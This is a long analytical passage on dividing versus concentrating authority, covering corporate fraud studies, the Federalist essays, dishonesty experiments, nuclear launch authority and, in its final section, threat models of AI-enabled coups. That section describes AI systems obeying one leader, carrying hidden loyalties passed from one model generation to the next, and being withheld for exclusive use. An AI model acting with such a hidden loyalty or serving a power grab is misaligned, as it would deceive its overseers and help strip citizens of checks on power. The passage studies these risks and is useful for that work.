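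Long (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)*, reports that companies whose chief executive had appointed all four senior executives were 20% more likely to commit fraud than companies whose chief executive had appointed none, and 12% less likely to be caught if they did. The corresponding figures for board appointments were 19% and 14%. Ties from a shared university, employer or club made no clear difference. Chidambaran, Kedia and Prabhala (2010), in *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud*, had found that such ties did matter in American enforcement cases from 2000 to 2006, but that the effect depended on how the ties had arisen.

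Counting only exposed frauds would miss most of this effect. Suppose the chief executives of a thousand companies appointed none of their senior colleagues, and the companies commit 50 frauds, of which the authorities catch 20. If the chief executives had appointed all of their senior colleagues, the companies would commit 60 frauds and the authorities would catch about 21. The number of hidden frauds would rise from 30 to about 39.

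Nobody can count hidden frauds directly, so Khanna and his colleagues used a statistical model that jointly estimates the chance of committing fraud and the chance of getting caught. The model can separate the two only if some of its factors affect one and not the other. If the researchers misjudged those factors, the 20% and the 12% could both be wrong.

*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (2014), their earlier summary, describes why they think appointments make fraud easier: frauds took longer to come to light, fewer people had to take part, and chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs afterwards. All three lower the expected loss in Becker and Stigler's rule, so the result supports the view that missing accountability is what corrupts. The chief executive may also have changed, since people who owe her their jobs have more reason to flatter her. But Khanna and his colleagues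 compared chief executives with the same time in office, so length of tenure cannot be the whole explanation.

Only one of the safeguards they examined, an independent audit committee, reduced the effect. The frauds in the sample mostly predate the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American auditing rules and made independent audit committees compulsory for listed companies. Long therefore questions whether the results still apply to false accounts. A newer study, *CEO Connectedness and Firm Transparency* (Luong, 2024), suggests that formal independence has not solved the problem. It found that companies disclosed less when the chief executive had ties to members of the audit committee, even after allowing for her power, her ability and the number of directors who had joined under her.

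### Troubled companies and strong heads

Another way to measure a chief executive's dominance is to compare her pay with that of the executives just below her. *The CEO pay slice* (Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer, 2011) calculates the chief executive's share of the total pay of each company's five best-paid executives. If the five earn $20 million between them and she earns $7 million of it, her slice is 35%. Unlike a comparison of salaries across companies, this ratio does not make chief executives look dominant just because their industry pays everybody well.

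Companies that gave their chief executive a larger slice had lower profits and a lower market value for their assets, and investors reacted worse when these companies announced takeovers. An earlier draft by Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer (2009) includes two findings closer to misconduct. Chief executives with a larger slice were less likely to leave their posts and more likely to receive share options at suspiciously good moments. An option lets its holder buy shares later at the price on the day of the grant, so a grant dated at a low point is worth more, and some companies had picked the date with hindsight.

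It is hard to tell what causes what. A company in difficulty may offer a star a huge salary to rescue it, and would then have a large pay slice and a low value caused by problems she inherited. The slice may also be large because she is much more important than her colleagues. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think their results as a whole fit managers serving themselves at the owners' expense. *CEO Pay Redux*, however, found that companies with higher-paid chief executives were worth more, and that giving a board stronger defences against takeover did not noticeably change what it paid. The two results can both be true, because one concerns how much the chief executive earns and the other how much more she earns than her deputies.

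The same problem affects the fraud study. A company with disordered accounts may hire a forceful outsider who replaces the whole senior team, and investigators may later blame her for a fraud that started before she came. A chief executive who already plans to cheat may also clear out colleagues who would object. Khanna and his colleagues tried to get around this by studying deaths, which are unlikely to be a response to trouble at the company. When a chief executive dies, her successor starts with few appointees of his own, and when another executive dies, the sitting chief executive has a vacancy to fill. The link with fraud remained in this test and in one that used the remoteness of the company's headquarters. The second test is less persuasive because regulators and reporters may find remote companies harder to watch.

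The evidence from the deaths makes it more likely that appointments cause some of the extra fraud. It is much weaker evidence that the chief executive had changed, because someone whose character had stayed the same would also find fraud easier among people who owed her their jobs. None of these researchers measured a chief executive's honesty before she took the post.

### The defence of founder control

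Founders defend special shares by arguing that outside shareholders are impatient. An investor who expects to sell within a year may prefer a higher dividend now to a research programme that pays off in ten years, and an activist fund can buy a stake and campaign to replace the directors. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore both. Meta's board gave this reason for opposing one vote per share, saying that its share structure lets the board and managers focus on the long term. Critics reply that the same protection makes founders less accountable (Fortune, 2026).

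The argument has some merit. Founders usually have most of their wealth in the company, so even one with 13.5% of the shares loses a great deal if it fails. A founder with permanent control also has no equivalent of the Brazilian mayors' final term, when they could not run for re-election. But the threat of losing the post cannot restrain someone whom nobody can dismiss, however much she values it.

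The benefit also seems to fade. Martijn Cremers, one of the economists who studied pay slices, later worked with Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste to compare companies with two classes of shares to similar companies with one. They found that investors valued the two-class companies more highly when they first sold shares to the public, but that this premium disappeared over the next six to nine years on average. Part of the early premium may reflect selection, since founders of especially promising companies can more easily insist on special shares. The fading premium still supports a time limit on those shares, like the one in the investors' proposal, over an outright ban. Meta has been listed since 2012, which is longer than the premium lasted on average.

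Such a limit would protect a founder while her plans are most likely to need protection, and then let other shareholders judge the results. It would not help people who own no shares. An investor who distrusts a founder can sell his shares, and he knew the terms when he bought them. An employee can leave, though usually with more difficulty. Someone whose town, job or news depends on the company's decisions may be unable to avoid their effects, and a rule of one vote per share would still give her no vote if she owns no shares.

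## Should authority be divided or concentrated?

Even if every share carried one vote, a company would still leave most of its decisions to a chief executive, because shareholders cannot vote on every contract. The harder question is who else should be able to stop her, and on which decisions. The best-known arguments for dividing authority and for concentrating it come from one series of essays urging Americans to ratify the constitution of 1787, and appeared in the same New York newspaper within six weeks of each other.

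### Rival ambitions

*The Federalist 51* (1788), probably written by James Madison, argues for dividing authority. Its argument does not depend on office making people worse. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," Madison wrote, and since officials are not angels either, a constitution has to make the government control itself. He saw elections as the main control, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions".

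Madison's main precaution was to use officials' self-interest to check other officials. A president who wants to keep his powers will resist a legislature that tries to take them, whether or not he cares about liberty, provided he has the legal means to resist and a personal reason to use them. Madison therefore wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and not to depend on them for their pay. He made an exception for how judges are chosen, because they need special qualifications and because he expected permanent tenure to end any sense of obligation to whoever had appointed them.

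By this standard, a board whose members owe their seats to the chief executive is hardly a check. Consistent with this, Khanna and his colleagues found more fraud at such companies. Directors also lack the judges' protection, because most of them need the company to nominate them again.

Madison knew that a check is itself a power that someone can misuse. He doubted that an absolute presidential veto over laws would be safe, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Under the Constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress can override a veto.

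### One person to blame

Alexander Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 70*, argued that one person should head the executive, the branch that carries out the laws and commands the army. He was defending the same constitution as Madison and accepted a large legislature. He thought speed in a legislature is more often harmful than useful, and that opponents of a plan make everyone think harder but stop opposing it when the law passes. In an executive with several heads, a dissenter can keep obstructing a plan until it has been fully carried out.

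Hamilton defended concentrated authority partly because it allows speed and secrecy, above all in war. He pointed out that the Roman republic had often turned to a single dictator in emergencies. The example is awkward, since Julius Caesar later used the same office to make himself ruler for life. Hamilton was more perceptive about committees. He wrote that people often oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it, and then keep objecting out of pride.

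His other argument was that sharing authority makes it hard to assign blame. The governor of New York could decide most things alone but had to share the appointment of officials with a council. When scandalous appointments came to light, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed his nominations, so the public could not tell who was responsible. Voters cannot remove the culprit if they do not know who it is. In Becker and Stigler's terms, sharing the decision had lowered each man's chance of getting caught, so a check meant to prevent abuse had weakened the deterrent against it.

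Hamilton went further and claimed that a small council is more dangerous than a single ruler. An "artful leader" can unite six or twelve people, who then have more influence together than any of them would have alone. The public also finds one person easier to watch. His example was the decemvirs, the ten magistrates who seized power in early Rome. He thought a group protects liberty only when it is large enough to make a conspiracy difficult.

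This disagrees with Madison less than it seems to, because he also relied on officials with different interests, who would find it hard to join forces. Hamilton's argument about blame is also conditional. He listed dependence on the people among the things that make an executive safe, and a president who loses the voters' confidence loses his post. Nobody can dismiss a founder who holds 61% of the shareholder votes, even though she is easy to blame.

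### Five people and a drastic step

Neither essay works out how much protection an extra person provides, but a simple calculation can. Suppose five people run a company that might take a drastic step, such as closing a factory. Each has a 5% chance of backing the step when it would be wrong and a 90% chance when it would be right. The 5% can cover an honest mistake, a bribe or a bad appointment, because the calculation is the same for each.

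Under *independent action*, any one of the five can take the step alone. Under a *shared veto*, several of them must agree first, and the strictest version requires all five to agree.

| Who must back the step | Wrong steps that go ahead | Right steps that go ahead | Wrong steps that go ahead if all five follow one boss half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular person | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of the five | 23% | almost 100% | 14% |
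| Any three of the five | 0.1% | 99% | 2.6% |
| All five | almost none | 59% | 2.5% |

If any one of the five people can act alone, the group avoids a wrong step only when all five reject it. The chance of that is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the group takes the wrong step 23% of the time. If all five must agree, a wrong step requires five errors at once, which happens about once in three million times. But all five approve a right step only 59% of the time, so the group blocks 41% of the steps it should take. Requiring a majority of three works far better than either rule.

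The majority also lets through fewer wrong steps and more right ones than a single decision-maker. So the case for one person in charge has to rest on something the table leaves out, such as Hamilton's points about speed and blame. The calculations assume that the five have time to confer and that nobody's behaviour depends on who will be held responsible.

The table also assumes that the five judge separately, which matters more than the number of signatures. If, half the time, all of them simply do what one boss wants, the majority's rate of wrong steps rises to half of her 5% plus half of 0.1%, or about 2.6%, more than twenty times as high as before. Requiring five signatures instead of three would reduce it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Deference makes it safer to let any one of the five act alone, because fewer separate people might go wrong, but the resulting 14% is still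 worse than the boss's 5%.

Requiring all five signatures rather than a majority of three is better only when a wrong step would be far worse than a missed opportunity. Unanimity stops a further 0.12% of wrong steps but also blocks a further 40% of right ones. If occasions for both came up equally often, a wrong step would have to do about 350 times as much damage as a missed right one for unanimity to be the better rule.

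### The keenest person decides

The high error rate under independent action can arise even if all five are honest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group whose members all want what is best for everybody and differ only in how good they think a proposal is. Each person's estimate is the proposal's true value plus a random error, and anyone who thinks the value is positive can go ahead alone. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the group, and that person's estimate is usually further above the truth in a larger group.

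If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful proposal is good, then the chance that at least one of *N* people goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the proposal is good. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. A majority vote among the same five would approve the proposal only about 3% of the time.

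One of their examples is the wealthy Australian landowner Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but one person's decision was enough. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same problem arises in reverse when any one person can stop something, because the most pessimistic person then decides. For example, one of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four support. The 41% in the table is for this case, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as a version of the same curse.

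They suggest several remedies. People can share what they know, though they may still disagree afterwards. They can act only if a proposal looks clearly good. In one version of the model, two people should each require an estimated value of at least 0.54 before acting, and four people should each require 1. Or they can agree to abide by a majority vote. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference the following year agreed on safety guidelines.

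If everybody followed the arbitrary rule of leaving the decision to the tallest person, the group would no longer be biased towards acting. In the model, this does nearly as well as the more complicated standards. This supports Hamilton, because it shows that one decision-maker can be safer than several people who can each act alone. But the rule does not prevent the tallest person's own mistakes, and a majority vote does better in the model.

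Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, though most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. If dissenters always deferred to such votes, much of what people now regard as progress might not have happened. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the others, and that the vote need not be limited to those able to act. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, rejects the idea more bluntly and complains that people cite it especially when they want to stop somebody else.

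The objection is strongest when the people entitled to vote have something to hide. The officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers worked for the government that the papers embarrassed. A sensible organisation might therefore require several people to agree before it takes a dangerous step, but let any one of them raise the alarm. This would cause more false alarms, but an unnecessary investigation usually does much less harm than an unnecessary factory closure or an unreported fraud.

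### When the second person joins in

Requiring a second signature is useful only if the second signer sometimes refuses. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested this with pairs of people in Germany who could cheat together. In each of 20 rounds, one partner rolled a die in private and reported the number. The other saw the report, then rolled a die in private and reported a number. If the two reports matched, each partner stood to earn that many euros; otherwise neither earned anything.

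Honest pairs would match about 16.7% of the time. The 20 pairs reported a match 81.5% of the time, and another 36 people who each played both parts alone reported a match 55% of the time. Half of the second partners claimed a match in every round. In five pairs, the first partner reported a six all 20 times and the second partner claimed to match every one. In the other fifteen pairs, only five second partners claimed a match every time.

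Pairs in the United Kingdom behaved much like the German pairs. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* notes that a separate replication by Wouda and colleagues found the same pattern but a smaller effect. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* (Du, Ma and colleagues, 2021) found more dishonesty in pairs even when the partners sat face to face, where shame might have restrained them.

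The second partner in these experiments could have stopped the cheating in any round, but would have lost money by doing so. Madison would not have expected much from such a check. When the second partner received €1 whatever happened, pairs reported matches about 42% of the time, roughly half as often as when that partner's pay depended on a match. That supports paying auditors a fixed salary, but 42% is still more than twice the rate expected from honest reports, so some people evidently lied to do their partner a favour.

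Shared profit cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *I Lie?* (2016, published in *Management Science* in 2018), Kocher, Schudy and Spantig showed 273 people in Munich a video of a die roll and asked them to type in the number. They paid €2 for a one, €4 for a two and so on up to €10 for a five, but nothing for a six. The researchers knew which video each person had seen, so they could identify every lie.

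Of the people who reported a die roll after deciding alone, 61.5% lied. Others discussed the roll in groups of three by anonymous online chat for up to five minutes, and then each person typed a number in private. In groups that earned money only if all three numbers agreed, 89.7% of reports were lies. In groups where each person's earnings depended only on their own answer, 86.3% were. Lying was more common after group discussion, and sharing the profit made no clear difference. People gave reasons for lying in 40 of the 78 groups and reasons for honesty in only 19. After the chats, participants also thought lying was more common among other people than they had before.

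These results undermine the assumption that people in a group judge separately. Kocher and colleagues sorted the people who decided alone into imaginary groups of three and calculated that all three members would have lied in about 9 of 39 groups. In the real groups that had to agree, all three lied in 35 of 39. Even in groups whose members had all reported honestly in an earlier round, between 79% and 92% of reports were lies, although some of those members had seen a five in the earlier round and so had no reason to lie then. Discussion can evidently lead a committee of honest people to do something that most of them would have refused to do alone. One simple precaution would be for each member to record a judgement before the discussion starts, though the experiment did not test this.

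Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, pooled 123 versions of such experiments with 10,923 participants. On average, groups took 36% of the maximum they could have gained by lying. The figure was 47% in laboratories and 13% in field settings, so the German and Munich results probably exaggerate how often colleagues cheat together at work. Groups also lied less when their lies hurt other people or a charity rather than just the researchers' budget. Most of the experiments lacked the kind of victims that a corrupt purchasing committee usually has.

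In the pooled results, groups whose members all earned the same from lying did not lie significantly more than groups whose members earned different amounts, so the case for giving a second signatory different incentives is weaker than the German experiment suggests. The choice of people mattered, however. In one experiment that first tested how readily participants followed rules, pairs of rule followers took about 16% of the possible gain, compared with 41% for pairs of rule breakers.

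In repeated games, people lied more when their partners lied, and more as the rounds went on. Leib therefore recommends that managers act on early signs of lying, and that organisations forgive whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing. Forgiveness gives each accomplice a reason to betray the others, which is close to what Madison had in mind.

These experiments do not show that a second signature makes things worse, since nobody asked the partners to check each other, and an auditor who approves a false claim risks her career. But they do suggest that a second person from the same team, with the same bonus, may add little. Having to agree in pairs did not restrain the robbers in the experiment by Bachler and colleagues either.

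### Handing over the decision

Hamilton's claim that sharing a decision hides the culprit can also be tested. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide. One student, the dictator, could choose an equal split of five points each, or an unfair split that gave nine each to the dictator and a second student and one each to the other two. In some groups, the dictator could leave the choice to the second student, who had just as much to gain from the unfair split. In some groups, one of the other two could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

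When the dictator handed over the decision and the second student chose the unfair split, the losers punished mainly the second student and largely spared the dictator. Dictators seem to have expected this, since they handed over the decision three times as often when the losers could punish as when they could not. About 40% of the second students then chose the unfair split, often enough to make handing over the decision the most profitable choice for the dictator.

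When groups played ten rounds, the losers kept sparing the dictators, and the dictators handed over the decision increasingly often. Dictators could even shift some of the blame by letting a die decide, with a 40% chance of the unfair split.

This supports Hamilton's view that people are bad at assigning blame when two people are involved, but it also counts against his remedy, because the dictator in this experiment held all the authority at the start. A sole ruler with subordinates can always let one of them take the unpopular decision. Companies do the same. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consulting firm that advertised temporary executives who would make the difficult choices and then leave, so that the permanent head would start "untainted" by resentment.

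Blame may depend less on how many people decide than on whether outsiders can see who decided what. Nobody could learn how New York's council had voted, but a board could publish each director's vote on a disputed contract. Being seen restrained the stronger punishers in the Bonn game. However, members may hesitate to say anything unpopular if their votes are published, and some decisions have to stay secret for a while.

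### Dividing a state

Countries differ in how much authority they leave to states, provinces and towns. *Decentralization and Corruption* (Fisman and Gatti, 2000) compared countries by the share of public spending that lower levels of government control. Countries where that share was larger had significantly less corruption on several indices.

*Political Decentralization and Corruption* (Fan, Lin and Treisman, 2009) used a survey that asked firms in 80 countries about their own experience of paying bribes, which is better evidence than an index of how corrupt a country seems to outsiders. Bribery was more frequent and cost firms more where governments had more tiers, and where there were more local officials for a given amount of local revenue. It was less frequent where local or central governments collected more revenue.

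The two studies are easier to reconcile if decentralisation covers two different arrangements. Adding tiers of government puts a firm in the position of the trader who needed a licence from two offices, since each tier can demand a bribe for its approval. Letting towns raise and spend their own money may give their officials a reason to compete for firms, because a town that demands too much may lose a factory to another.

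That explanation is only a guess, and comparisons between countries are weak evidence. Countries that share public money widely also tend to differ from others in wealth, size and history. The causation could also run the other way, since a corrupt central government has good reason to keep control of the budget. The evidence does not justify a general rule that moving power away from the centre either reduces or increases corruption.

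### The order to use nuclear weapons

The United States both divides and concentrates authority over its nuclear weapons. Below the president, it gives more than one person a veto. Nobody may work on a nuclear weapon alone. Two officers must turn their keys together to launch Minuteman missiles from underground silos, and a launch normally takes commands from two of the five control centres in a squadron. But the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, without the consent of Congress, the defence secretary or anyone else. The officers who receive the order have to confirm that it came from the president, but it is not their job to judge whether it is wise.

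The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began partly as a check on the armed forces. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Harry Truman ordered the military not to drop any more atomic bombs without his express permission. He did not want a general to be able to make that decision.

The main argument today for letting the president alone order a nuclear launch is speed. A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast would take less. By the time officers had detected an attack and briefed the president, there might be ten minutes left to decide whether to launch American missiles before they were destroyed. A committee might not be able to meet in that time, let alone agree. Supporters also argue that a committee would weaken deterrence, because an enemy who expected it to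 be divided might risk attacking. They add that voters would know whom to hold responsible if one person made the decision.

The argument against giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is that all the safeguards at lower levels fail if the president is the one who is wrong. A president may be ill, drunk, badly advised or furious. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, his defence secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on any unusual order, though he had no legal authority to add that check. False alarms are another danger. In November 1979, a training tape made American warning computers show a large, false Soviet attack. Officers discovered the mistake within minutes, but a president under pressure to decide within ten minutes has little time to wait for a correction.

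A shared veto may have prevented the use of a nuclear weapon at least once. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to a well-known account, its exhausted captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, refused to agree. Participants have given different accounts of how close the captain came to firing.

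American officers must refuse an illegal order, and General John Hyten, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal. This is a weak safeguard because military lawyers have already reviewed the standard attack plans, so an order to carry one out would look lawful, and the president can replace an officer who refuses.

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a stronger check in 2018. Before a nuclear first strike, the defence secretary would have to certify that the order was genuine, and the attorney general that it was legal. They could slow down a reckless president and would have to put their names to the decision. But the president appoints both and can dismiss them, so the proposal fails Madison's test. Two officials who usually follow the president add much less protection than two who judge separately. Members of Congress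 do not owe their seats to the president, and a bill first introduced in 2016 by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war. Critics reply that a public debate would warn the enemy, and that allies rely on the threat that the United States might use nuclear weapons first.

A mistaken first strike could kill millions of people and bring retaliation on the country that launched it, so it could easily be more than 350 times as bad as missing a good opportunity to strike first. By the earlier calculation, requiring several independent signatures would then make sense even if they blocked many justified strikes. Retaliation is different, because if an enemy believes a veto could block it, the veto may make an attack more likely. Speed also matters much less for a first strike, which a president may have days to consider. Submarines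 at sea reduce the urgency of retaliation too, since they could probably survive an attack and respond later.

One possible rule would let the president answer an attack alone but require that a first strike have the consent of someone the president cannot dismiss. However, in the first few minutes a false alarm looks like an attack, so a president who believed a false alarm would launch a first strike under the rule for retaliation.

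## What concentrated control over advanced AI would change

A president who orders a nuclear strike alone still needs officers to turn the keys. Rulers also need people to arrest opponents, collect taxes and keep power stations running. These people can refuse. The central worry about concentrated control over advanced AI is that machines could do their work instead, so that a ruler would need hardly anyone's cooperation.

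### Refusal as a check

The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote in *Reflections on Violence* (1969) that "no government exclusively based upon the means of violence has ever existed." Even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and informers. Governments have always been far better armed than rebels, yet revolutions sometimes succeed, because weapons are useless once soldiers stop obeying. In the Hungarian Revolution, the weapons changed hands within hours. Arendt thought only robot soldiers could change this, by letting one man destroy anyone he pleased at the push of a button.

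Whether soldiers refuse to join a coup depends partly on what they expect of one another. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers in a coup want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so each does what she expects the others to do. A minority can therefore take over a country even if most soldiers dislike it, as long as none of them knows how the rest feel. Soldiers' expectations of one another also protect established democracies. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who tried to overturn it could expect little help from them.

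Rulers backed by the army still need other people to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied and the country could not function well without them. He thinks a government with sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who would not cooperate.

The check is far from perfect, since many tyrants have found enough willing helpers. But it can work even if most people are fairly obedient. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, each with a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide separately, the order gets through about 11% of the time. Now suppose ten copies of one AI system, which also has a 20% chance of refusing, hold those posts. The copies will tend to make the same choice, so the order gets through about 80% of the time. Replacing the officers would remove most of the check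 even if the system were as scrupulous as they were. Real officers fall somewhere between these cases because, as Singh argues, they watch one another, so their decisions are partly linked.

People could also lose this check without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on income tax has good reason to keep its citizens educated and employed, but less reason if most of its revenue comes from AI companies' profits. Moritz von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, likewise describes modern democracy as the product of unusual conditions that may not last.

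Today power is still widely spread. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by Davidson's colleague Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. An 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar describes how this could change while elections continue. In this scenario, voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most and are content because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

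### Three risk factors

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group could seize a state by relying on AI instead of human supporters. It focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design. They stress that such systems would have to be far more capable than those of April 2025, and they identify three risk factors.

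The most visible change would be an AI workforce that obeys one leader. It could be created without an open plot. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so he can reasonably ask that military systems follow his orders. The designers would probably also train the systems to follow the law, but if they did not specify which takes priority, a system might carry out an illegal order. Writing better instructions is hard because the courts and the president may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and generals may not want a machine to choose between them. Davidson told AXRP that under current law it might be perfectly legal to program American military robots simply to obey the president.

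An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to work for an army or a ministry while advancing somebody else's interests, as a human spy does. Forethought thinks executives of leading AI companies are the most likely to arrange this. In 2025, doing it secretly in a prominent system would have been very hard because it took so much technical work. If AI systems did the research, an executive could tell them to do that work, and each generation of systems could build the same loyalty into the next, long before any army tested the product. Detection methods will also improve and might expose these loyalties, but the company with the best AI may be the only one with the expertise to check it.

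The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought expects them to hold back the most dangerous abilities for longer, often for good safety reasons, while a few executives or officials insist on unrestricted access for themselves. This would be dangerous even if no army or ministry had adopted AI, because those few people could use the strongest systems for political strategy, propaganda or weapons research that nobody else could match.

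Each factor makes the others more likely. An executive who has replaced his staff with obedient AI systems has no employees left to object when he orders a hidden loyalty to himself built into a system. That system could work well for him and deliberately badly for everyone else, in effect giving him exclusive access to its full abilities. At every stage AI would replace someone who might have refused, resigned or told a journalist. In Becker and Stigler's terms, the gain from abuse would be control of a whole country, while the chance of getting caught would fall.

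### How likely it is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is only an even chance that both happen, the overall risk is about 12%, plus any risk from the other cases.

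Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company leader make up about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives for this lower figure is that the company's own government could notice the threat and step in.

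These numbers are personal judgements with wide ranges. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make someone's opinions consistent with one another, but not better informed. No event like this has happened, so there is no record to check the numbers against. Estimates also vary widely between people. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum post based on its author's own simulation, puts the chance that the world is heading for stable autocracy above 50%. The simulation is weak evidence for that outcome, which is also different from rule by 25 people. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because it comes with a reason that other people can dispute.

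In her June essay *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) is more worried about companies. She accepts that the leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months will mean a much larger difference in ability. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the present pace.

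Other companies' systems might then be useless against the leader's. Cotra, using Anthropic's model as her example, writes that we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". The police and the army would depend on a single supplier, whose systems might be loyal to the company or its chief executive. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

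A commenter on the essay, Linch, replied that a partial or full government takeover of the AI companies was much more likely, and also worrying. Like nonplus, Linch expects the government to win. Cotra describes a case in which research speeds up so much that a government may have only months to notice the danger and act, while its own security already depends on the company's systems. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will improve and how quickly governments can respond, and very little is about what chief executives are like.

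### Whether the argument needs Acton

In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about their report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) summarise the danger in three steps: humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and the AI seizes power for that group. The argument requires someone in control who is willing to use the AI this way, but it applies whether power made them willing or they already were.

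Someone who misuses control over advanced AI may have been willing to do so before gaining it. The evidence that ruthless people are better at gaining power is mixed, and Anderson and his colleagues found that disagreeable people gained no more of it than agreeable ones. But an average is less reassuring when only one person will hold power. If 10% of mayors are thieves, a country with a thousand towns has about a hundred thieving mayors and nine hundred others to compare them with. If one person controls the most powerful AI and the same rate applies, there is a 10% chance that a thief controls all of it.

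Honest people also make mistakes. Thomas Austin meant no harm when he imported his rabbits. A ruler can misjudge a war or an epidemic, and the people who make him think again are often those who could resign, refuse or vote him out. Good AI advisers might prevent many such mistakes, but he would still have to ask them the right questions and accept the answers.

Advice helps less when people disagree about values, because a ruler may know all the relevant facts and still want something most people reject. Creighton's popes persecuted heretics for the sake of the Church, and better information about heretics would not have stopped them. A group that took control to protect freedom would have a similar problem. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy*, a forum essay about artificial superintelligence, points out that liberal democracy is better than totalitarianism, but that locking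 it in permanently would rule out any better form of government people might discover later.

Mistakes and bad rulers matter much more if nobody can undo the results. Forethought warns that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup might stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals. This risk is easy to overstate, because delegating decisions to AI does not in itself disempower people for good, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where people have lost all realistic means of recovering their influence over the future.

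Even a small share of rulers who would take permanent control is a large risk if nothing can stop them. Suppose 5% of rulers would do so if they could, and holding power changes none of them. A country with working checks occasionally gets such a ruler and recovers. Without those checks, the first such ruler to take office stays in power permanently. After fourteen rulers, the chance that this has happened is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

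If Acton was right and power doubles the share of rulers who would do this to 10%, the chance of having had at least one such ruler passes 50% after seven rulers instead of fourteen. The danger is more urgent if power corrupts, but it exists either way.

The corrupting effect of power would matter more if a well-meaning person took permanent control. Suppose a decent ruler has a 1% chance each year of becoming a bad one. If the law limits her to eight years, she has about an 8% chance of turning bad in office. If she rules for fifty years, the chance is about 40%. Flattery and filtered information would also affect her for decades, and she would have no final audit or election to think about. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that careful, public-spirited people will win control of the strongest AI before somebody worse does. Such people could make mistakes or impose values that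 others reject even if power didn't change them, and if power does change people, nobody can rely on them to stay careful and public-spirited.

We cannot estimate the size of such an effect from any existing study. The leaders in Bendahan's experiments had at most three followers and could earn tens of dollars. The Brazilian and Italian mayors had real power, but voters, prosecutors and higher levels of government could stop them. Chief executives need staff who can resign. Absolute monarchs and dictators seem a closer match, but they still needed soldiers and officials. They also weren't chosen at random, so a historian who lists their crimes lacks a comparison group, as Acton did.

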